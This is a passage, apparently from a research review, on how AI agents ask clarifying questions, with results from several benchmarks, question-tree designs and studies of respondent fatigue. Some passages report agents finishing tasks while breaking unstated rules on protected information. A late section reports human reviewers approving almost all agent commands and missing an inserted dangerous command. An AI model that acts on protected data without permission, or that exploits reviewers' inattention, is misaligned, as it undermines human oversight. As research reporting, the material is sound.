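| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

The citations supported the reports about as well as before, so a reader could not tell from the sources that a report had not addressed the intended question. When a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the surgery, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood from their lungs. DR Tulu does not support follow-up messages, which gives it little reason to ask questions, but that doesn't explain why it so rarely stated an assumption.

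Whether an agent asks also depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or absent. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Agents asked in about 27% of incomplete runs in one harness and 9% to 11% in the other three, and the harness made more difference than the model.

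With complete instructions, agents finished the work in 77% of runs. When the goal was missing, they finished it in only 14%. When a constraint was missing, they finished it in 78% of runs but complied with the unstated rule in only 5%, and no run did both. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish the work without knowing about a prohibition. It still seems reasonable to judge agents by some of the unstated rules, because those rules covered protected information and a careful agent could have asked for permission first.

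### What to ask about, and whether the person can answer

Bug reports are useful for comparing questions because tests show whether the resulting repair works. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted what reports leave out into six types:

- what error occurred
- what should have happened instead
- how to make the repair
- how to reproduce the problem
- which software versions are involved
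- what outside documents say

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-5 rewrite reports to omit one to three pieces of information, then gave the rewritten reports to a coding agent. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

Information about the error was most strongly associated with success, perhaps because an error message often points to the faulty file. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking of the six types is not settled.

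Asking for useful information doesn't help if the person can't provide it. Someone reporting a bug can usually copy an error message or give their Python version, but they are unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. This measure is approximate, because people may know more than they wrote or may have forgotten what they once knew.

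The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. Training rewarded questions that the user could answer, that asked for information linked to success, and that were neither generic nor already answered in the report. The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
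|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, so the important difference is that it asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and a current one might ask better questions without special training.

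When the researchers stopped rewarding the model for asking questions the user could answer, the trained model still asked 2.5 questions per report, but the coding agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, slightly more than it fixed with no questions. They suspect that exchanges without useful answers clutter what the coding agent has to read. The agent in the database study by Li and colleagues also asked questions that the user couldn't answer.

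### Do assistants ask about what matters?

CLARITI learned what tends to matter across many bug reports, whereas Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, calculated whether each missing fact mattered in a particular case. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several more facts about the day.

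In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts equally often, while one that considers its plan when choosing questions should learn the fact about vehicle 1 more often.

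They measured a fact's importance by the regret of the safest plan available to an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has no regret if the agent knows only the records, but has some once it also knows the other facts. An agent that values each question separately could therefore fail to ask about the limit, just as Boutilier's example assistant failed to ask two questions that were useful only together.

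Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the 43 tasks. The researchers used these sessions to build a simulated operator, which answered questions from four models on all 43 tasks. The results cover what each model learned before submitting its first plan, but the question counts are for the whole task.

| Model | Questions | Facts that change the plan | Twins | Unworkable first plans |
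|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts in advance, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

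The test was harder than ordinary work because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. This rule stopped agents from collecting every fact at once by asking "Any other constraints?", but a real dispatcher might well have replied that vehicle 1 had to be back early. The failure rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often these models would fail with a cooperative colleague. Open questions would still miss some facts, though, because people often forget to mention things they know.

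### Too many questions and too few

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues compared how five models released in 2025 asked questions. They removed information from tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then let agents question a simulated user. A language model reviewed the runs in which an agent had asked something, looking for signs of asking too much or too little.

| Model | Asked, tool-use tasks | Asked, coding tasks | Judged to ask too much | Judged to ask too little |
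|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

The last column understates the problem because it excludes runs in which the agent asked nothing. But asking rarely is not always a fault, since agents could fill some of the gaps themselves. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the coding tasks whether or not it could ask questions, while GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could.

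On the tool-use tasks, both models gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet 4.5 asked about half as many questions as the other model. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues added a note that the user was waiting to answer. With a note that the user was very busy, it asked 124 and gained about a third less from asking.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could do more harm than omitting a detail. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, whereas an agent given no file may realise it has to ask. The AM-Bench results on goals fit this explanation. Nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment, and the success rate was 25% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, success would have risen to 32% for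 ambiguous goals and 37% for missing ones.

### Why training favours answering at once

A model trained on single exchanges writes one response, gets a score, and never receives a reply. If a request has two equally likely meanings, a guess is right half the time and a question never counts as right, so the model learns to guess. Su and Cardie suggest that human ratings add to this, because raters reward responses that look helpful. Tests of finished models have a similar bias. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that current benchmarks supply detailed instructions and score only whether the agent carries them out correctly.

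Letting a model hold conversations during training is not enough to make it ask clarifying questions either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about financial tables. After training on example conversations that included clarifying questions, it never asked one. When training also rewarded correct final answers, it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of ambiguous requests. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model tries, so a model that almost never asks has few chances to learn that asking helps.

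The CIGAsk method adds two rewards, one of which is for asking at the right time. If the request is ambiguous, the model gets +0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for not asking. People have labelled each training request as ambiguous or clear, and the label determines which reward applies.

The other reward is for asking a useful question. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

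reward = 0.3 × [ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and CIGAsk limits the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is 0.

In one example, a user asked for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. During training, a frozen copy of the model has to score the questions, because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring as it learns. When the researchers let the model score its own questions, its answers got much worse.

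The table shows what each reward contributed. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer.

| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Plus reward for correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus reward for useful questions only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
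| Plus reward for timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The fully trained model would still annoy many users. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so around three in five of the requests the model queried were already clear. The reward for timing partly explains this. If the chance that a request is ambiguous is p, the average reward is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking. Asking therefore earns a higher average reward whenever p is above one third, even when the request is more likely to be clear than ambiguous. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for querying clear requests.

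Other training methods have produced similar rates of asking. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear.

### Ask, or assume and say so?

In the results above, agents often fail for lack of information that a person could have supplied, which seems to favour asking more questions. But most of the experiments compare asking with guessing silently, rather than with stating an assumption, which may take less of the person's time than a question. An assistant also has less need to ask when the person can easily correct a mistake, as in the REVOIR experiments.

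Suppose the assistant archives newsletters more than a year old and tells the owner that it took "old" to mean this. The owner needs 5 seconds to read the note and another 40 to correct a wrong assumption, while answering a question in advance would have taken 15. If the chance of a wrong assumption is p, the note takes 5 + 40p seconds on average, which is less than 15 when p is below one quarter. This assumes that the owner reads the note and that the assistant can undo its work.

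The evidence on stated assumptions is mixed. In three of four comparisons, Wen and colleagues found that the quality of research agents' reports fell more when the agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing a gap. The statements may not have caused the difference, because agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which also produce worse reports. The researchers also scored the first report, so the scores did not reflect whether a stated assumption helped the reader to correct it. But correcting a long report takes more than 40 seconds, because the person has to read enough of it to see the problem and then wait for another. For long reports, it is usually better to ask a question before the search begins.

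An assistant can also show a draft instead of asking some questions. In Ask2Decide, agents could revise a rejected plan twice. On the easy and medium tasks, three of the four models ended with plans close to the best possible on average, although many of their first plans had been unworkable. On the 17 larger tasks, most final plans were still very poor or unworkable. The human operators could see whether a plan would work, which real users often can't. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they didn't mention the fact that would have corrected it, so an agent may have to follow a rejection with a specific question.

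Drafts are probably most useful when the person hasn't decided yet. The owner with no policy on newsletters could look through a proposed list and remove two. When a phrase is ambiguous but has one likely meaning, the assistant can usually just state its assumption. Asking a question is better when only the person knows a fact and a wrong guess would waste a lot of work or do something permanent.

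None of these options helps when the assistant doesn't notice that the request is missing a detail, which is especially likely when that detail is a prohibition. So the owner should state prohibitions in the original request, and the assistant should ask before deleting anything or opening protected files, even if the request seems complete.

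## Breaking a goal into a tree of decisions

A goal such as "build a system to manage our conference" is less complete than a bug report that lacks one or two details, because it leaves dozens of decisions open. Some of these decisions arise only after others. For example, someone has to decide to hide reviewers' names from authors before it makes sense to ask how long to hide them. One way to handle such a goal is to split it into parts and keep splitting them until each one is a question the person can answer on its own.

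### Value trees and decision trees

A value tree shows what matters and how much. The goal is at the top, the branches are objectives, and the lowest level lists attributes that someone can score. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models* (1987), Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John built a value tree to compare nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. They asked 37 non-experts how important the tree's attributes were.

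For an inbox, the owner might give 70% of the weight to not losing important mail and 30% to avoiding clutter. If contracts account for half of the first objective, their weight is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. The assistant can then score each way of filing mail on every attribute, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results.

A decision tree shows which further choices follow from each choice. (In decision analysis, the term usually covers chance events as well.) The person follows only the branches their answers lead to, whereas every branch of a value tree counts towards every score. A value tree requires judgments about importance, such as how much clutter matters compared with lost mail, while a decision tree requires answers about what to do, such as whether any attachments should stay in the inbox.

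### A small tree for the inbox

Suppose the assistant uses this decision tree:

1. Should any messages with attachments stay in the inbox? If so:
   - From anyone, or only from known senders?
   - Permanently, or for a month?
2. Should any unread messages stay in the inbox? If so:
   - From anyone, or only from known senders?
   - Permanently, or for a month?

Each half of the tree has five possible results: "no", or "yes" with one of four combinations of follow-up answers. The whole tree can therefore produce 5 × 5 = 25 rules. An owner answers two questions if they say no to both main questions, and six if they say yes to both. If yes and no are equally likely, the average is four.

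The owner who wants to keep attachments from known senders and archive everything else also needs to give four answers: "yes", "known senders", "permanently" and "no". The assistant could not find this rule with its original four questions, which each covered one feature. It can find the rule with the tree because a follow-up question can combine two features, though somebody first had to include that follow-up.

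Suppose the owner says no to the first question because the word "attachments" makes them think of the leaflets that come with newsletters. The questions about senders and time never appear, and the assistant archives the contract from a colleague. A mistake further down the tree does less harm. If the owner wrongly chose "for a month", the contract would at least stay in the inbox for a month.

The assistant should therefore check early answers more carefully than later ones. Repeating a main question would catch a random slip, but not a misunderstanding of the word "attachments". It would be better to show the person what a "no" rules out, for example by asking whether to archive this particular contract.

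### The "grill me" instruction

Programmers now use trees like this with coding agents. In *My 'Grill Me' Skill Went Viral*, Pocock (2026) published a skill, a short file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It begins "Interview me relentlessly about every aspect of this plan". The agent must go down each branch of the "design tree", resolving the dependencies between decisions one by one. It must look up any answers it can find in the existing code and recommend an answer to every question it asks. Pocock added the recommendations so that users could say yes when the best answer was obvious. Sessions often last about 45 minutes.

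By August 2026, the skill had switched from asking one question at a time to asking in rounds, though users could still tell it to ask one at a time (Pocock, 2026, *The /grilling Skill*). Each round contains every question whose prerequisites the user has already settled, a set Pocock calls the frontier. In the inbox tree, the first round would contain the two main questions, and the second would contain any follow-ups those answers opened. Thirteen questions typically take about three rounds.

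Asking questions in rounds saves waiting, but the agent judges which questions depend on each other. It may put two questions in the same round and discover later that the answer to one should have changed the other question. Some users still prefer one question at a time, including people who read slowly or work in a second language.

The instruction also separates facts from decisions. An agent sorting email could count how many messages have attachments, but it would have to ask the user whether to keep them. If it makes those decisions itself, the plan contains its opinions instead of the user's. Weaker models sometimes start building after a couple of questions, although the instruction tells them to wait until the user confirms that both sides understand the plan.

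*Start using /grill-me* (Ouyang, 2026) reports 751,600 installations of the skill by 5 August 2026. This shows that people want to be questioned, but not that their plans are better as a result. *The /grill-me Skill* (Pocock, 2026) describes a common failure in which the user answers "agreed" to forty questions and ends up with a plan that the agent wrote. The session feels productive because it was long. Recommended answers make this failure more likely because they can sway the user.

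Some questions also can't be settled by talking. Someone may not know whether they want one long form or three short pages until they try both. Pocock advises building a rough version, looking at it, and then going back to the questions.

### Spec Kit's five questions

GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of tools for writing a specification before the code, strictly limits questioning. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, the clarify step comes after the user describes what to build and before the agent plans how to build it. The shorter path for small features skips the clarify step.

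The instructions, reproduced in Shared Context's *speckit-clarify*, have the agent check the draft against ten categories, including data, security, unusual cases and what the project should not do. The agent marks each category clear, partial or missing, lists at most five questions, and asks them one at a time. Each question comes with a recommendation and either offers two to five options or needs an answer of no more than five words. The agent immediately writes each answer into the specification, replacing any statement that the answer contradicts.

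If more than five categories remain unclear, the agent ranks them by impact multiplied by uncertainty. This is a rough substitute for calculating the value of information.

Spec Kit's clarify step is closer to a checklist than a tree. The agent prepares its questions before hearing any answers. An answer can make a later question unnecessary, but the instructions include no step for adding follow-ups, so the agent covers many topics without going far into any of them. Spec Kit also limits the number of questions, though the agent has to list the important points it did not have room to ask about. Pocock rejects a limit because some plans need three questions and others need fifty.

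### A question tree for performance requirements

A decision tree can also adjust a draft. *Conjecture and Inquiry* (Wang and Chen, 2026) starts from written requirements such as "The system should support at least 1000 concurrent users." This wording leaves unclear whether supporting 990 users would be a failure or nearly as good. The paper's system, IRAP, turns the requirement into a curve that gives a satisfaction score from 0 to 1 for every possible level of performance.

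IRAP's tree has seven alternative questions on five levels. The person chooses which part of the curve to change, then whether to add detail or move a value, and in which direction. At the end of the path, IRAP makes one small change and returns to the top of the tree. By default, it repeats this process for five rounds in total.

In one example, a system has to handle at least 200 requests per second. IRAP draws a first curve based on how people adjusted a similar requirement in the past, and the person then refines it.

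| Round | Change | Satisfaction curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 at 195, 1 at 200 |
| 1 | lower the zero point by 10% | 0 at 175.5, 1 at 200 |
| 2 | raise it by 5% | 0 at 184, 1 at 200 |
| 3 | add a point halfway | 0 at 184, 0.5 at 192, 1 at 200 |
| 4 | add another point | 0 at 184, 0.5 at 192, 0.75 at 196, 1 at 200 |
| 5 | raise satisfaction at 192 by 10% | 0 at 184, 0.55 at 192, 0.75 at 196, 1 at 200 |

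The person wanted the curve to give 0 at 180 requests per second, 0.6 at 195, 0.8 at 198 and 1 at 200. At 195, the first curve gave 0 and the final one gives 0.70. The second round partly reversed the first, which had gone too far. A wrong answer is easier to correct here than in the inbox tree because no branch is permanently ruled out.

On 45 real requirements, IRAP's curves had a typical error of 0.014, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 for four language models that could also question the person. But the comparison favoured IRAP. The language models could ask five questions in total, while IRAP had five rounds, most of which took at least three choices in the example above. Wang, Chen and their collaborators answered the questions, and they already had the target curve in mind. The result shows that the tree can lead someone to a curve they already know, which is easier than helping them work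 out what they want.

IRAP's first draft can also be misleading. For example, a bookshop and a nuclear power station both require a response within 5 seconds, but the bookshop would tolerate up to 6.05 seconds and the power station only 5.1. If IRAP bases its draft for the power station on the bookshop, the draft will be further from what the power station needs.

### The Aporia study

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking about small decisions helps programmers keep track of what an agent builds. The participants, eight students and six professional engineers, worked on software for managing an academic conference and had 25 minutes for each of two tasks. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to give organisers a ranked list of eligible reviewers.

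Each participant used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for the other, with the same underlying model. Aporia showed five yes-or-no questions at a time, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. Participants could also comment, ignore a question, or enter a decision of their own. Aporia kept their decisions in an editable list, the Decision Bank, and wrote tests to check the finished code against each one. Claude Code wrote a prose plan for participants to review and asked questions only occasionally.

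Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in response to a question. Part of the difference arises because every click on "yes" counted as a decision. The researchers also divided participants' messages to Claude Code into decisions by hand, so that count depended partly on their judgment.

After each task, participants described the policies in their software from memory, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF.

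| Average per task | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described policies that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code but not described | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Mental demand, as rated by participants | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Effort | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Frustration | 1.79 | 1.43 |

Only the difference in conflicts was statistically significant. There was about one wrong belief for every two tasks with Aporia, and slightly more than one per task with Claude Code. On average, there were 61% fewer conflicts with Aporia. The estimated reduction was 79% in a statistical model that adjusted for the task and the order of the tools.

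The extra decisions did not make the work feel harder. Several participants said that answering yes or no was easier than thinking of the question themselves, and nine said that Aporia had raised points they had not considered. Their confidence was also steadier with Aporia. Participants rated their confidence before and after a survey that made them go through their design. The two ratings were strongly correlated when they used Aporia (0.70) and only weakly when they used Claude Code (0.26). Seven participants voiced doubts when they had to describe what they had built with Claude Code.

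These results measure how well people understood the result, not how satisfied they were with it. A programmer could accurately describe a policy that they disliked, or one that the conference's organisers would reject. The closest measure to satisfaction was how successful participants felt, and the difference between Aporia (3.71) and Claude Code (3.50) could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show which part of Aporia helped. The questions made people think about each policy, the list reminded them of their answers, and the tests may have made the agent follow those answers more closely.

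The study is also weaker evidence for trees than for small decisions, because Aporia treats decisions as mostly independent and keeps them in a flat list. Some participants were unsure what order to answer in, how the decisions were related, or when they had made enough. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest adding follow-up questions in future work. For example, a rule that only authors and assigned reviewers may see a paper's page could lead to a question about other pages that show the same data.

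Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Three had trouble changing direction partway through. Many said they would choose Aporia when they were uncertain or the task was critical, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

### When splitting a branch adds weight

Decision analysts have long objected to trees because the way someone divides a goal can change how much its parts seem to matter. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight value trees that described three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that had more detail. This is called splitting bias, and Weber and colleagues believe it happens because spelling out an attribute brings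 it to mind.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a more mechanical explanation, in which people start by giving equal weight to everything in front of them and then adjust too little towards what they think.

Suppose the owner of the inbox gives clutter 60% of the weight and lost mail 40%, but when asked for weights, starts from an equal split and moves only halfway to the true values. With two items, the owner starts at 50% each and ends with 55% for clutter. If the assistant splits lost mail into contracts, invoices and personal messages, the owner starts at 25% for each of the four items and ends with 42.5% for clutter and 57.5% for lost mail. An assistant that archived doubtful messages under the first weights would keep them under the second, although the owner wants the same thing.

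Weighting the two main objectives first and dividing up lost mail afterwards would bring clutter's weight back to 55%. But weighting in stages is biased toward an attribute that stands alone near the top of the tree, because that attribute starts with a large share. If the owner's true weight for clutter were only 10%, weighting in stages would produce 30%, while the list of four items would produce 17.5%.

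Asking both ways makes a correction possible, and *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tests this remedy on employees of an electric utility. In the first inbox example, the starting points for clutter were 50% and 25%, and the final weights were 55% and 42.5%. The gap shrank by half, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, so the owner adjusted halfway, and the only true weight that fits both answers is 60%. Real answers also contain random errors, so the estimate would be less exact.

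It is less clear how strongly the bias affects any one person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* suggests that the weights people give mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another. If so, an assistant should not assume that an attribute weighted 40% matters exactly twice as much as one weighted 20%.

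Weber and colleagues found somewhat less bias in methods that inferred weights from judgments of whole options than in methods that asked about each attribute. An assistant could show the owner two complete inboxes, one cluttered and one missing an invoice, and ask which is worse. Conjoint analysis collects judgments of this kind, which can also show when a person's answers about the parts contradict what they want overall.

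A decision tree assigns no weights, so splitting bias does not apply directly. A similar problem is still likely, because ten questions about security and one about ease of use will direct most of the person's attention to security. Spec Kit forbids the agent from asking two minor questions while a more important category remains unclear, which may help.

### The branch nobody thought of

An interview that follows a tree ends when the person has dealt with every branch the questioner drew, even if the questioner missed some. The inbox tree has no branch for calendar invitations, for example, so an owner could answer every question correctly and still find next week's invitations in the archive.

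Kasibatla and colleagues list unasked questions as a main risk of their approach. Aporia lets people add their own decisions, but they can add only the ones they remember, and these may not fit the project. For example, one participant asked it to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the software had no data on mentoring or funding.

Spec Kit's fixed categories are useful because they prompt questions about topics, such as accessibility, that neither the user nor the agent may have thought of. But a general checklist will miss whatever is peculiar to the project. To find those issues, Pocock relies on the model's knowledge of how systems fail and recommends using the strongest model available.

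Showing the owner real cases can reveal a missing branch with less effort than asking more questions. Before archiving anything, the assistant could show the owner a few dozen messages picked at random from those it intends to archive. If one message in twenty is an invitation, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one. The owner would probably recognise the problem at once, and the assistant could add the branch.

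## What happens to answers as questions accumulate

The calculations so far assumed that a person's twentieth answer is as reliable as their first. If people become less careful as they go, extra questions help less than calculated and eventually make the result worse. Survey researchers have looked for this decline for about thirty years and found less of it than many expected. People who repeatedly approve a computer's actions do much worse than survey respondents.

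### Four processes behind "fatigue"

The word "fatigue" often covers several processes, including one that improves answers.

| Process | What changes in the person | What changes in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | They lose concentration | More random mistakes, until they take a break |
| Satisficing | They settle for the first acceptable answer | Quick answers, ignored attributes, the first option or the same option again and again |
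| Habituation | They stop reading a prompt that keeps coming back | Quick, identical answers to that prompt, but normal care with one that looks new |
| Learning | They understand the task, or their own wishes, better | Fewer mistakes, often with quicker answers |

Response times alone can't separate these processes. An owner who spends ten seconds on the first email and two on the thirtieth may have stopped reading, or may have worked out what to look for. To tell which, the assistant needs some questions whose right answers it already knows. Tiredness and boredom are even harder to tell apart. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) treats them as one effect because both add errors.

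### How many choices a survey can ask for

Much of the worry about long surveys goes back to a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, in which people made up to 16 choices, each between two options, and their answers became noisier as they went on. Daly later joined Hess and Hensher to check whether this was typical.

They measured noise with a number called scale. In their model, the value a person places on an option in question t is

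αₜ × (value of the option's attributes) + random error

where αₜ is the scale for that question. Suppose one of two options is better by 2.2 units. The person picks it 90% of the time if αₜ is 1, but only 75% of the time if αₜ is 0.5. Tiredness and satisficing should lower the scale as the survey goes on, and learning should raise it.

Hess and colleagues found no general decline in answer quality in several data sets from different countries, with up to 16 choices per person. The surveys had shuffled the order of the choices, so hard questions at the end could not be mistaken for fatigue. People also became less inclined to favour an option regardless of its attributes, whereas satisficing would have made them more inclined to do so. The earlier studies they reviewed had mixed results. In some, answers improved over the first six to ten choices, then got worse in two of these studies. In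 another, the sixteenth and last answer was the most reliable.

A harder test followed in 2015, when political scientists had 4,921 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, make 30 choices between imaginary presidential candidates. Each person saw between 4 and 20 attributes per candidate, always including education and party. If people stopped paying attention, these two attributes should have predicted their choices less and less well. Party shifted a candidate's chance of being picked by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. For education, the figures were 19, 15 and 14. Most of the decline came between the first and second choices, too early for tiredness to explain it. A separate sample of 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel gave similar results.

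The steady effect of party doesn't prove that people weighed everything, because someone who looked only at party throughout would also produce it. But the effects of other attributes, such as age and military service, stayed steady too. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues ran this experiment. In *Beyond the breaking point*, they also varied the number of attributes, using choices between Senate candidates or hotel rooms.

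Whether answers get worse can depend on whether people take the survey on paper or online. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people to choose between high-speed internet services. Those who answered by mail were consistent throughout, while the answers of those who took the survey online got worse. People can put a paper form aside and return to it, and those who bother to mail it back may be more committed. But being online can't be the whole explanation, since the people who made 30 choices on Mechanical Turk were also online. They were used to taking surveys, and the subject was familiar. Someone comparing internet contracts, or the parts of a complicated policy, may tire sooner.

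Jiang, Penn and Hu (2025), in *Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments*, compared real choices with hypothetical ones, where less is at stake, in three data sets. They found no significant learning or fatigue, and no significant difference between the two kinds of choice. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three studies of 32 choices each, at different levels of complexity. The researchers looked for fatigue in what people reported, their answers to trap questions, and how well a model fitted their choices. They found fatigue, but concluded that it has limited consequences for people who run such surveys.

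These results are reassuring if an assistant needs to ask 10 or 20 varied questions, but they are averages over many people. If one respondent in twenty gives up halfway, the average barely changes. An email assistant has only one owner, though, and that owner may be someone who gives up halfway.

### Approving the same thing again and again

Browsers show a warning when they can't confirm a website's identity. In data from Chrome in 2013, people overrode the most common type of warning 82% of the time and a rarer type, for expired certificates, 57% of the time. They also overrode the common type faster. This looks like habituation, but the common type may also have been a false alarm more often. The same users still heeded more than three quarters of warnings about malicious software.

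Habituation can be quick. Weinberger and Felt's *A Week to Remember* cites a brain-scanning experiment in which people processed a security message less after seeing it once, and much less after seeing it 13 times.

In a three-week experiment, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an unfamiliar app store. They were told to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. At the start they refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and students whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop. They may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they said yes.

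AI agents have made approval prompts far more common. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and attributes this partly to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

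A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be paying attention. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful ones. We can only tell these reviewers apart by checking which commands they rejected.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid software testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each session, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

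The decline is consistent with habituation, but about 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early, so something other than accumulated prompts must explain most of the failures. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and some may not have understood the command. Those who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly, but the gap is too wide for that interest to explain.

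Answers to survey choices probably stay reliable for longer than answers to approval prompts, because survey questions vary and either answer may be right. An approval prompt interrupts other work, and the answer is nearly always yes. If people approve 97% of prompts, each answer provides at most 0.19 bits of information on average.

Checking an assistant's work can easily take the same form. The earlier sample of 30 messages due for archiving had a 79% chance of including at least one calendar invitation, but the owner may not notice an invitation after a long run of newsletters. If they notice each invitation only half the time, the chance of discovering the problem falls to 53%.

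### When another question makes the result worse

Suppose the assistant again asks about each of the four features once per round and takes the majority answer for each. The owner's error rates in this table are invented, and rise from 10% in the first round to 50% in the last two, where the answers are no better than chance.

| Round | Error rate in this round | Questions so far | Chance that all four features are right |
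|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 | 66% |
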